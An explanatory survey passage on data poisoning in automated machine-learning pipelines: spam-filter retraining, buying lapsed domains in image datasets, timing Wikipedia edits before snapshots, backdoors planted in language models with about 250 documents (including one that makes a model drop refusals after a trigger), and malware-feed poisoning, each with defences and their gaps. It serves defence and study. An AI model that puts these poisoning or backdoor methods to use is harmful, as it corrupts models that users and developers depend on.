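# Security of automated model training and data collection without human review

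## How an automated training pipeline works and where attackers can enter

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. A spam filter, for instance, is trained on a large set of messages that people have already sorted into wanted and unwanted. Senders change what they write, so the firm that runs the filter has to retrain it on newer messages. In many firms, a chain of programs called a pipeline now collects the data, prepares and labels it, trains a model, tests the model and releases it to users. Retraining is automated when a schedule, a volume of data or a measured change triggers it, without a person starting it.

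Automated training pipelines are vulnerable because outsiders supply much of their data. Someone who can write part of the training set can influence the resulting model, and in a fully automated pipeline, customers may depend on that model before anyone has checked the data, the labels or the model itself. *WAPP* (2026), a study of web firewalls whose rules come from live traffic, includes the training data in the attack surface, meaning the places where an attacker can get in.

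Automated pipelines can retrain models many times a day. *Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Xin, Miao and colleagues, 2021) examined 3,000 pipelines at Google that trained over 450,000 models in about four months. On average, a pipeline updated its models seven times a day, and 1.12% of the pipelines did so more than 100 times a day. The figures are five years old, come from one company and include parallel models that teams trained for comparison, but no team could read a test report for each of 100 updates a day.

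### The stages, and the checks people used to make

Google Cloud's *MLOps* describes a manual process in which data scientists do every step by hand and pass a finished model to engineers, who deploy a new version only a couple of times a year. In the automated process, the same steps run as code.

An automated training pipeline starts by collecting data. A program copies new records into the pipeline's storage, a step called ingestion, and an automatic check confirms that the expected columns and values are there. Previously, a data scientist picked the sources and looked at the records. In the next step, transformation, code turns the raw records into numbers that a model can use. The pipeline computes summary statistics for these numbers, but no analyst plots them and asks about the odd ones. Each example then needs a label, which is the right answer that the model is to reproduce. Automated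 pipelines take labels from user reports, another model or a measurement instead of from paid annotators.

Automation changes training least, since a program starts it with stored settings where a data scientist once typed a command. Testing changes more, because a fixed rule replaces a person's judgment of the results. The pipeline scores the new version, called a candidate model, on held-out data (examples not used in training) and compares that score with a baseline. It stores the candidate in a registry of versions. If the candidate passes the release gate, the check before public release, a program switches users over to it, which engineers used to do after running their own tests. The pipeline then logs the model's inputs and outputs and its users' reactions, and the log feeds the next round of data collection.

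A current system at Meta works in nearly this way. *Look Before You Launch* (Askari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes LEAP, a model that predicts how fast a computing job will run on each type of chip, so that a scheduler can choose the chip that gives good value. Every night a program retrains LEAP on the last 30 days of jobs, about 750,000 of them, and tests it on a day left out of the training data. The program then saves the new version and updates a pointer so that later jobs use it without a code change. The measured speed of each job placed using LEAP becomes training data for the next night. Askari and colleagues describe no accuracy threshold that would stop the pointer from being updated, and the pipeline drops only rows whose speed is missing or zero, so any other false measurement would enter the training data. The exposure is small because the data come from inside Meta and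 a wrong prediction mostly wastes money, but neither of these limits applies to a pipeline that reads strangers' messages.

About half of the pipelines that Xin and colleagues examined had standard steps that validate data and models and block a release when they find errors, though other teams may have written their own checks. Only one retraining in four led to a release. Some new models failed a check or did no better than the model in service, and others were held back because the system limited how often it released models.

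### What starts a retraining run

Google Cloud lists five triggers for a training run: a person's request, a schedule, the arrival of enough new data, a drop in measured performance, and drift, which is a change over time in the data the model receives. An attacker can learn a schedule by watching, and can set off the data-driven triggers by sending more or different data.

In the Google Cloud design, the pipeline stops and people investigate if incoming data break the expected format. If the format is right but the statistics of the values have shifted, the pipeline retrains so that the model can follow the change. This is useful when customers' habits have changed, but a flood of planted messages also shifts the statistics and so triggers a run that trains the model on those messages. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, describes the same weakness in detectors that guard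 industrial plants. Operators retrain these detectors on data from the running plant to keep up with natural drift, and an attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during that period can make the detector accept a real attack later.

### Why firms automate anyway

Training pipelines are automated mainly for speed, especially where opponents keep changing their methods. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) cites an estimate of 560,000 new malware samples a day, a volume that has pushed security vendors away from manual analysis.

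*Building a System to Automatically Retrain and Launch Models* (Moore, 2022) is a first-hand account from Abnormal, an email-security company. Attackers were sending several innocuous emails before the one with the phishing link, and they kept changing topics and bait. Launching a new model by hand was slow. An engineer compared it with the old one on held-out logs, then measured what it added to the whole detection system, since a model can perform well alone but add only false alarms. The model then ran in "dark mode", flagging live messages without removing any, and then in active mode. The engineer wrote up the results in a launch document for the wider team, which reviewed it.

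Abnormal replaced most of this with a stored configuration and a scheduler. In Moore's example, a spam model retrains once a week on two weeks of logs and must beat the old version on the most recent week. Software compares the metrics and writes the reports. Moore says automation speeds up adaptation, saves hours of work and makes models reproducible, but gives no figures. Reproducibility also helps security, because under the manual process the team could not always tell what data had produced an old model, and nobody can trace poisoned data without that record. The test is a weak spot because its messages come from the same logs as the training data, so an attacker who can shape the logs can also shape the test.

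### An invented message filter

The worked examples use an invented pipeline with fixed numbers. A company retrains its spam filter every night, adding 100,000 new messages to the training data and keeping each message for 30 days. A full training set therefore holds 3 million messages, and each message is used to train 30 successive versions of the filter. The pipeline labels a message as spam if users report it and as legitimate otherwise. It releases each new version automatically unless its accuracy on 20,000 held-out messages is more than 0.5 percentage points below the current version's. The company's reviewers can read 400 messages a day.

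A half-point drop in accuracy on 20,000 messages means that a candidate can get 100 more wrong than its predecessor and still be deployed. Reviewers see 0.4% of a night's intake. If an attacker plants 100 messages among the 100,000 and reviewers choose messages at random, the chance that they see none of the planted ones is about 0.996^100, or 67%. Over 30 such nights they would see about 12 planted messages, but could recognize them only if they looked wrong.

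The pipeline has to test both versions on the same held-out messages. LEAP's accuracy ranged from 73.5% to 80.6% over 30 nights as its training window and test day moved, and a half-point rule would be useless with swings that large.

### What poisoned data can do

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. The crudest form, which NIST calls availability poisoning, makes the model worse for everyone until people stop using it. In a 2008 attack on spam filters, researchers wrote spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter came to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and blocked good messages. Standard accuracy measures usually reveal such damage. In the invented filter, a loss of more than 100 held-out messages would stop the release.

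A targeted error is much harder to detect. The attacker wants the filter to misclassify only a few chosen inputs, such as every newsletter from one rival firm, and uses accounts to report those newsletters as spam. Suppose the rival sent 20 of the 20,000 held-out messages. If the new filter blocks all 20, its accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points and it still passes the accuracy check.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. The first published case, from 2017, used a small patch and a false label on some training images, and the trained classifier then gave the attacker's answer for any image with the patch. In the message filter, the trigger might be an odd phrase that lets spam through. The accuracy test can't detect this backdoor unless the held-out messages happen to contain the phrase.

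Poisoned examples don't need false labels either. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls the content of an example and someone else labels it correctly. NIST considers this realistic for malware detection, where anyone can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform and antivirus signatures supply the labels. Against the message filter, an attacker could send harmless messages that contain the unusual phrase. Nobody reports them, so they are correctly labeled "legitimate" and a reviewer would find nothing to correct. The attacker later uses the phrase in spam to get it past the filter. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors with false labels.

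### Who can reach the pipeline

Someone who controls a public web page can offer text or images to any pipeline that collects from the web, but usually cannot set the label or be sure that the pipeline will collect the page. A user account is more useful to an attacker because its owner can send messages, set labels by reporting other people's messages, and then query the released model to check whether the poisoning worked.

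Pipelines often use data, pretrained models and software libraries from suppliers without verifying them. In the malware study by Dolejš and colleagues, the poisoned data enters through an external feed of samples.

An attacker has the most power with control of a machine account, which is a login, key or token used by a program rather than a person. Depending on the account's permissions, the attacker can edit the labels, the test set or the model file directly instead of relying on poisoned data. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey of security for devices that connect to the brain, warns that an intruder in the pipeline could substitute a model version or gradually corrupt the retraining loop. The intruder may be an employee or an outsider with a stolen release credential. Even read-only access helps an attacker, because someone who knows the data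 or the model can design a stronger attack.

It is hard to tell how often attackers use each route. Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, studied 89 attack scenarios and found that the most targeted phases were testing, inference (running a finished model), training and data collection. The scenarios include attacks on finished models as well as poisoning, and cover only what people chose to report, so the study doesn't measure how often poisoning occurs.

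### What automation changes

All of these attackers existed when people trained models by hand, but automation improves their odds. With a nightly schedule, they know when planted material has to be in place, and they get a new attempt every night. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has a 5% chance of getting a harmful candidate released and that attempts are independent. Over 30 nights, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%. If a team launches only twice a year, the same attacker's chance over the whole year is just under 10%.

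Model outputs also feed back into the training data. The message filter determines which messages users see, and users mostly report what they see, so each version affects the labels used to train the next. A pipeline that runs unattended at night also needs standing credentials, keys that let programs read the data, write to the registry and move the release pointer. There is also less time to notice a mistake. On a cycle of about five hours, like the one the coding-tool company Cursor has used, a bad version may be followed by several others before the first complaint arrives.

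In *SecMLOps*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose a way to restore human checks. They give security duties to eight roles, from the business owner to a dedicated security engineer, and list threats for each phase, including an attacker who slowly shifts the data so that the model shifts with it. They require provenance, a verifiable record of where data, code or a model came from and what has happened to it since. A data scientist and the security engineer must both approve every retrained version. They also call for a "golden dataset" of verified clean samples, equal in size to at least 10% of the training data, as a fixed reference for comparison.

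For the message filter, 10% is 300,000 messages, which would take the reviewers 750 days at 400 a day. By then the training data would have been replaced 25 times. A reference set of 4,000 messages would take them ten days, which makes it a more plausible starting point. Two approvals a night are manageable, but at 100 updates a day approvals would become a formality. Zhang and colleagues tested the framework on a single pedestrian-detection system, and their experiments concern technical defences against poisoned labels and manipulated images. It is still unclear whether the roles and approvals themselves prevent attacks.

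For the message filter, the gaps fall as follows.

| Stage | Entry point | Missing check |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Anyone who can send a message; an outside data feed | A look at who sent the new messages and why their number rose |
| Transform | A software library that the code imports | A comparison of raw messages with processed ones |
| Label | Accounts that file false reports; harmless messages that carry a trigger | A second opinion on the 99.6% of messages that no reviewer reads |
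| Train | Code, settings or a pretrained model from a supplier | Confirmation that the run used the approved code and data |
| Test | Held-out messages, if they come from the same stream as the training data | A search for triggers and for harm to a single sender |
| Store | A machine account that can overwrite model files | Proof that the stored file is the one that passed the test |
| Release | A machine account that can move the release pointer | A person who asks what changed since the last version |
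| Log use, collect again | Messages and reports that attackers adapt to the filter's latest decisions | A separation of independent evidence from the model's own influence |

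## Collecting data from the open web

Models that write text or recognize images learn largely from web pages. Developers collect these pages by the billion with crawlers, which are programs that follow links and save what they find. Nobody can read that much, so poisoned pages are easy to hide. Getting a crawler to collect them is harder, because an attacker usually doesn't know which pages it will visit or when. For years, most researchers studying poisoning skipped this step and assumed that the attacker could already change the training data.

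*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to poison training data collected from the web. An attacker can buy web addresses that a data set already lists, or edit a public page shortly before a program copies it.

### Buying addresses that a data set already lists

Many image data sets are distributed as lists of web addresses, because storing and sharing the images themselves would be expensive and would raise privacy and copyright problems. LAION-400M, for instance, is a public list of about 400 million image addresses, each with a caption taken from the page where the image appeared. Anyone who wants to train on the data set runs a downloader, which fetches each image from its address, sometimes years after the list was published.

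Carlini and colleagues call their first attack split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different things at the same address. Suppose the maintainer finds a photograph of an apple at an address and records the address with its caption. Two years later, the site's owner lets the domain registration lapse, and the attacker buys the domain and puts another picture at the old address. From then on, for as long as the attacker keeps paying for the domain, everyone who downloads the data set gets the attacker's picture with the maintainer's caption. The attacker can't change the caption, but can choose domains whose captions suit the attack.

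In 2022 the team looked up the domains in ten data sets, checked which of the lapsed ones were for sale and ranked them by images per dollar. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or of COYO-700M, a similar list of about 750 million images. That is roughly 40,000 images in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled 0.02% to 0.79% of each of the ten data sets. The paper's revised table, which adds three newer data sets, gives 0.01% to 0.61%. Old lists are the most exposed, but new ones are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of it.

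These figures matter because people still download the data sets. The team bought six lapsed domains for each data set and logged the requests that arrived, answering with an error message so that nobody received false data. In six months, they counted over 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

They then tested the effect on their own copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten words, such as "apple", they picked 1,000 captions that contained the word and replaced their images with one unrelated picture. Each set of 1,000 images was 0.00025% of the data, and the domains for all ten words would have cost at most $1,000. A model trained on this copy gave the unrelated picture the false label for six of the ten words. In a second test, the poisoned model made a filter for unsafe images flag a harmless picture in nine cases out of ten.

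### Editing a page just before the snapshot

The second attack, frontrunning, requires control of a page for only a few minutes. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and volunteers undo about half of bad edits within five minutes. But model developers train on complete copies of the site, called snapshots, which Wikipedia made on the 1st and 20th of each month when Carlini and colleagues studied it. If a bad edit is online when the copying program reaches the article, the edit stays in that snapshot even after a volunteer removes it from the site.

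The attacker therefore has to predict when the program will reach a given article. Making a snapshot of the English Wikipedia took nearly a day. Several programs worked in parallel, each going through its share of the articles in numerical order and at a steady speed. An article copied nine hours into the last snapshot would come up about nine hours into the next:

predicted time ≈ start of this snapshot + (time the article was copied last time − start of last snapshot)

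Wikipedia published the time each snapshot started, but not when the program copied each article. The team could work out the copying times from the public edit history by checking which edits had made it into the snapshot. Allowing for errors in both steps, an attacker could place an edit within about an hour of the copying, on average. About 32% of the edits that volunteers eventually undid had stayed up for longer than that.

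From these measurements, the team estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. They made no edits themselves. The estimate assumes one attempt per article and ignores the bans and rate limits that would stop anyone editing on that scale. Estimates for 35 other languages ran as high as 25.3%, because smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and the timing is easier to predict. An attacker targeting a single article would have a much better chance than these totals suggest, because they could restore the edit each time a volunteer removed it.

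The message filter's nightly run is just as easy to predict.

### How many poisoned documents are enough

Language models start with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Larger models usually get more text, so a fixed number of poisoned pages makes up a smaller share of it. Earlier studies assumed the attacker controlled a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%, which is an unrealistic amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on that share.

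The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in sizes of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data for each of these eight set-ups and ran every combination three times.

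A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. An attack counted as successful if the model's output had a perplexity more than 50 points higher with the trigger than without it. Perplexity is a score that rises as text becomes less predictable.

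With 250 documents, the attack worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens in the largest training set, so a person reading at random would almost certainly never see one.

A second series of experiments used Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters. The team started from a half-trained version and added documents that switched from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned text from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on how many poisoned documents the model had trained on. Further training on only clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. How fast it faded depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned documents, but they had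 too few cases to find a rule.

Fine-tuning is the later stage in which developers train a model on example conversations, so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. At this stage the team planted a more dangerous backdoor by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public model from Meta, to refuse harmful questions unless the trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. For the backdoor that switches the model to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% whether the data set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The order of the examples mattered more than the amount of clean data. When all the poisoned examples came first and a long run of clean ones followed,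 the Llama backdoor almost disappeared.

The poisoned models answered normally without the trigger, and Pythia's scores on standard tests hardly changed. An accuracy check like the message filter's would have passed these models.

### Challenges to the 250-document result

The result holds for simple behaviours in fairly small models. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish and German because they could measure both during pretraining, and their largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that making a model produce gibberish is very different from making it steal data, and that nobody has shown that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data. Souly and colleagues also leave open whether complicated behaviours need more documents.

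It is also unclear whether the backdoor would survive the rest of training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites Souly and colleagues as evidence that planted behaviour survives later fine-tuning, but their own appendix suggests otherwise. As a stand-in for safety training, they trained the backdoored models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and for Pythia, similar training brought it almost to zero. The test favoured the defender, because the new examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, which a real developer wouldn't know. Even so, the 250-document result does not prove that a poisoned web page can control a finished chatbot.

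Souly and colleagues placed their documents directly in the training data. Text on the open web gets there only if a crawler finds the page, a program extracts the text, and filters let it through. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the odds for one cheap method, posting comments on other people's websites. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers train on, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments with poisoned ones in their own copies of these pages and ran the copies through the software behind Dolma 3, a public training set. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives odds of about 0.13%.

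At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages, most of them without a comment section, to get 250 comments into the training data. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. The comparison with Souly and colleagues favors the attacker, though, because the documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while the test comments averaged 37.5 words. The simulation also leaves out spam protection on the websites' own servers, which would block some of the posts.

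Graf and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that praised one company over a rival, for example Boeing over Airbus. The largest clean model preferred the attacker's company 52.5% of the time, and poisoning 0.001% of the training text raised this to 63.7%. After ordinary fine-tuning, the poisoned model's rate fell to 53.6%, compared with 51.3% for a clean model given the same fine-tuning. The smallest models kept much more of the effect after fine-tuning. Even this lowest amount of poisoned text is about 520,000 tokens, or some 10,000 comments of 50 tokens each, which is 40 times the 250 documents in the headline result.

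Some developers have another model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the kind of gibberish that Souly and colleagues used, but kept about two-thirds of the false claims about companies. Rewriting may therefore be less effective against believable claims than against crude backdoors.

For an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general, the share of poisoned text does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched pairs of models, one clean and one with randomly corrupted text, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law:

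Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here Δ is the relative rise in perplexity, ε is the poisoned share of the training text, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Cutting the poisoned share to a tenth cuts the damage to a tenth if a is 1, and to a hundredth if a is 2. Halder and colleagues prove that a would normally be 2 if the best model shifted smoothly as poison was added. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, and they suggest that rare examples with a large influence are the reason. They used much higher shares of poison than the backdoor studies, so their result doesn't contradict the 250-document finding. The results probably differ because adding clean text helps correct general errors but does little to correct a backdoor, since clean text rarely contains the trigger.

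### Poison that people have released

Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had already used split-view poisoning by searching for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. In CC3M, a list of 3.3 million images for which they had the originals, they found one such domain, owned by a reseller who showed advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but they checked only a few thousand of its 5.6 million domains. They could easily have missed an attack on a handful of images.

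Some people openly try to poison the data that crawlers collect. The Poison Fountain service generates false technical text and faulty code. Website owners who object to AI companies taking their content can set their servers to forward crawlers' requests to it, and it produces something new for each request. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, checked 322 of its documents by hand and found at least one error, such as a made-up fact or broken logic, in 68%. They also ran its code through the public filters used to prepare the training data for StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models. The filters accepted 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub.

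They also checked where the output of such tools had ended up. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three of the tools. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain, while 495 came from Nepenthes, a "tarpit" that traps crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense pages, mainly to waste their time. The documents came from three sites, all belonging to the tools' developers, and Common Crawl had no record of the one independent Poison Fountain site that the team checked. One Nepenthes page had reached FineWeb, a public pretraining data set. More could easily follow, since adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised the share of tarpit text that passed the filters from 16.4% to 91.9%.

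Zhang and colleagues trace the poisoned documents into the data, but not into a trained model. The fourteen documents are a negligible part of an archive measured in petabytes. The 250-document threshold doesn't apply to them, because they contain many different errors and no common trigger. Any effect is probably the general damage that Halder and colleagues describe, which depends on the poisoned share of the training data. AI companies' own crawlers may have collected far more poisoned documents, but the companies don't publish what they store.

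Nightshade, a tool for artists, alters images so that a model trained on them learns to connect a word with the wrong picture. People downloaded it 250,000 times in its first five days, but we can't tell from the number of downloads whether any released model has learned from altered images. In laboratory tests, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt the output for one prompt in the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. The protection weakens if developers adapt their training or enlarge the images first.

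Commentators often describe the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian news, as an attempt to get propaganda into chatbots. A chatbot that repeats a claim from one of these articles may have learned it in training, or it may have just retrieved the article, since many chatbots search the web while they answer. To tell the difference, a tester would at least have to turn search off, and ideally compare models trained with and without the pages.

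### What each defence misses

A content hash is a short code computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file gives a different code. If the maintainer publishes a hash for every image, the downloader can discard any image that no longer matches. This stops split-view poisoning completely, as long as the downloader checks the hashes and the attacker can't change the list of them. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six data sets, including LAION-400M, added hashes of their images. The team also added an optional check to img2dataset, the downloader that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. But three large data sets released after the warning had no hashes. Two older data sets did include hashes, but only one of the six most popular downloaders for each could check them.

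Hashes are unpopular because checking them discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the others had probably been resized or saved in another format. Perceptual hashes tolerate such changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match one. A firm that runs its own pipeline can avoid the problem by keeping a copy of everything it collects, if it can afford the storage and has the right to keep the material. Neither a hash nor a stored copy helps if the page was already poisoned when it was first collected.

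Wikipedia could defend against frontrunning by copying its articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker could no longer aim an edit at a particular minute. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to remove a bad edit, so the chance that an article is copied within that time is about 2.5/24, or 10%. An attacker with many accounts could improve those odds by restoring the edit. Wikipedia could also copy each article, wait a day, and then apply any corrections that trusted editors had made in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate that waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to its snapshots.

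The company could also hold each night's 100,000 messages for a day before training the message filter on them. Users would have more time to report spam, but the filter would learn about new kinds of spam a day later. The delay wouldn't help with harmless messages that carry a trigger phrase, because nobody reports them. Delaying the use of Wikipedia edits has the same limitation for false statements that look plausible, and for articles or languages that few people watch.

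A source allowlist limits collection to approved sites. It would keep out Poison Fountain's own address and most unknown websites, but it would also exclude much of the variety that makes web data useful. It wouldn't stop frontrunning, since any sensible list would include Wikipedia, or poisoned comments that strangers post on approved sites. A list for code would also include GitHub, where a tool called Slopinator already uploads projects containing poisoned code. Someone else can also take over an approved domain if its registration lapses.

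Checks on domain ownership deal with that last case. Registration records show when someone last bought a domain, so a pipeline can hold back material from any site whose owner has changed since the site was approved. Changed content alone is a poor warning sign, because 4.1 million of LAION-400M's 5.6 million domains had at least one modified image within about five months of the dataset's release. Judging by the search of CC3M, flagging only sites with both changed content and a new owner produces few false alarms. But ownership checks can't detect a hacked site, a poisoned comment or an owner who poisons their own pages, as Poison Fountain's users do.

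Graf and colleagues suggest catching poisoned comments by comparing copies of the same page from different crawls and treating newly added user text as higher risk. Developers could also remove comments before training, or filter them separately from the main text. Graf and colleagues haven't tested how much poison these measures would stop or how much useful discussion they would remove.

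## Filtering, transforming and labelling data by machine

After a pipeline collects a record, programs decide whether to keep it, then convert it to numbers and label it. Each program checks something easy to measure, such as the record's format or how unusual it looks, and an attacker can design records that pass. Mistakes at this stage are hard to correct later because training treats every label as correct.

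### Checks on format and statistics

The format check at ingestion compares each record with a schema, which lists the expected fields and values. For the message filter, a schema might require a sender, a date, some text and a label that is either "spam" or "legitimate". The check catches broken software, such as a mail server that starts sending empty texts. A poisoned message passes because it has all the right fields.

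Pipelines also compare the statistics of new data with those of old data, such as the share of messages that contain a link. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) describes an attack that leaves these figures unchanged because it alters how often two features occur together, but not how often each occurs. In one example, the researchers altered CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photos in which 42% of the pictures show men and 45% show people with high cheekbones. They replaced photos of men without high cheekbones with photos of women without them, and replaced the same number of photos of women with high cheekbones with photos of men with them. Both percentages stayed the same, but every man in the data now had high cheekbones. Image generators trained on the altered data learned the false link, with no loss of picture quality.

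The attacker needs to control much of the data. In this example the attacker replaced 58% of the photos, and in a test with another pair of features the effect shrank roughly in proportion to the attacker's share of the data. Checking pairs of features would expose the change, but a filter with 1,000 features has 499,500 pairs. A computer can count that many overnight, but if one pair in 1,000 shifted by chance, the company would get about 500 false alarms every night.

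### Quality filters and outlier filters

Pipelines for language models also try to remove badly written text. The Dolma 3 software that Graf and colleagues tested applies three filters in turn. Fixed rules on things such as length, repetition and blocked addresses passed 28.8% of the pages with planted comments. A language check passed 40.4% of those, and a classifier that scores writing quality passed 47.1% of the remainder, which makes 5.5% overall. Only 7.2% of the same kind of pages passed with their original comments, so the filters removed nearly all pages, whether poisoned or not. The filters also score whole pages, so whether a planted comment gets through depends heavily on the rest of the page.

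Converting a web page into plain text can block an attack by accident. Graf and colleagues found that automatically placed advertisements don't get into training data, because the extracted text doesn't include their main content.

Quality classifiers can catch poisoned text that is badly written. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes an attack that plants a secret response in a language model. An off-the-shelf classifier rated all the poisoned texts as low quality, but the researchers had not tried to disguise them.

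An outlier filter removes examples that differ from the rest, on the assumption that poison is rare and unusual. Activation clustering, for example, uses the internal values a model computes for each image to split every class into two groups, then flags the smaller group. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The method cut the success rate of one backdoor from 91% to 4%, but another backdoor still worked 94% of the time. Another method, EPIC, drops examples that stand apart from the others during training. Against one attack with 500 poisoned images, it discarded about 20,000 images, including only about 60 of the poisoned ones.

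### Requiring several models to agree

A pipeline can also accept a file only if several models agree on it. Dolejš and colleagues tested this on a simulated feed of Windows programs that a security firm uses to retrain its malware detector. Of their 12,500 files, 40% trained the firm's detector, 20% arrived through the feed, 20% trained the filter and 20% were used for the final test.

The attacker can't see the firm's detector, so he trains a substitute on public data. The substitute is a different type of model and catches only 77% of malware, compared with 95% for the real detector. The attacker takes working malware and adds harmless material from legitimate programs, either imports (entries in the list of outside functions a program uses) or sections (whole blocks of the file). The malware still runs. He uses a search procedure to look for additions that make the substitute more likely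 to classify the file as harmless. Adding eight imports and eight sections changed the substitute's classification of 50.8% of the malicious files, while adding two imports changed it for only 2.9%.

The altered files then enter the feed. In the main experiment, the labeller marks them all as benign and the firm retrains its detector on them.

| Added to each malicious file | Poison in training data | Recall | False alarms | ROC AUC | Threshold |
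|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 0% | 0.947 | 3.2% | 0.992 | 0.597 |
| 2 imports | 2.85% | 0.860 | 0.9% | 0.992 | 0.794 |
| 2 sections | 5.81% | 0.934 | 2.1% | 0.993 | 0.674 |
| 8 imports and 8 sections | 6.73% | 0.931 | 2.0% | 0.992 | 0.700 |

The smallest alteration lowered recall (the share of malware that the detector catches) the most, even though files altered this way made up the smallest share of the training data. Out of 1,000 malicious files, the detector missed about 140, up from 53. Dolejš and colleagues suggest that lightly altered files lie closer to the line the detector draws between malicious and benign.

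The ROC AUC hardly changed. It is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. The poisoned detector still ranked malware above benign files, but its threshold, the score at which it raises an alarm, had changed.

The threshold probably rose because the firm sets it to limit false alarms, and it counts a false alarm whenever a file labelled benign gets a high score. The mislabelled files still look like malware and score high, so the firm has to raise the threshold to keep the count down. Real malware that scores between the old and new thresholds then gets through. The drop in actual false alarms, from 3.2% to 0.9%, fits this explanation. If it is right, the firm could recover most of the lost recall by resetting the threshold on a small set of files with trusted labels. A release gate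 that checked only AUC would miss the problem.

When the labeller correctly marked the altered files as malicious, the detector's performance stayed stable, so the damage came from the false labels. Dolejš and colleagues don't give the figures for this result, and the experiment doesn't show how often a real labeller would mislabel such files.

The proposed defence is a filter made of three models, one for the distribution of bytes, one for text strings and libraries, and one for the file's structure. A file enters the training data only if all three agree. The filter stopped 95.6% of the poisoned files and kept 84.5% of the clean ones. The structural model alone caught 94.2% of the poisoned files, so the other two added only 1.4 percentage points. They would give little protection against an attacker who learned to fool the structural model. The 95.6% was also measured on the most heavily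 altered files, with eight imports and eight sections. The files with two imports, which did the most damage, may be harder to catch.

Suppose 100,000 files arrive and 1% of them are poisoned. At these rates, the filter catches 956 of the 1,000 poisoned files and misses 44. It also withholds about 15,345 of the 99,000 clean files (15.5%), so only about 6% of the withheld files are poisoned. If the message filter had the same rates, the company's reviewers would need 41 days to read what it withheld in one night.

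The company could discard the withheld files unread, but it would lose 15.5% of its clean data, probably starting with the newest kinds of file, since the models are most likely to disagree about those. If the company missed 44 poisoned files every night, it would take only six nights to reach the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor. Dolejš and colleagues tested only a single round of poisoning.

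### Searching for poison with a few verified examples

Correct labels don't stop clean-label poisoning. For this case, Han and colleagues propose SAGE, a method that starts from a few images an expert has verified as clean or poisoned and looks for others that resemble the poisoned ones. On CIFAR-10 they used 22 verified images, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. A separate network, trained on a different image collection, turns each image into 256 numbers in such a way that similar images get similar numbers. SAGE then estimates the probability p that an image is poisoned:

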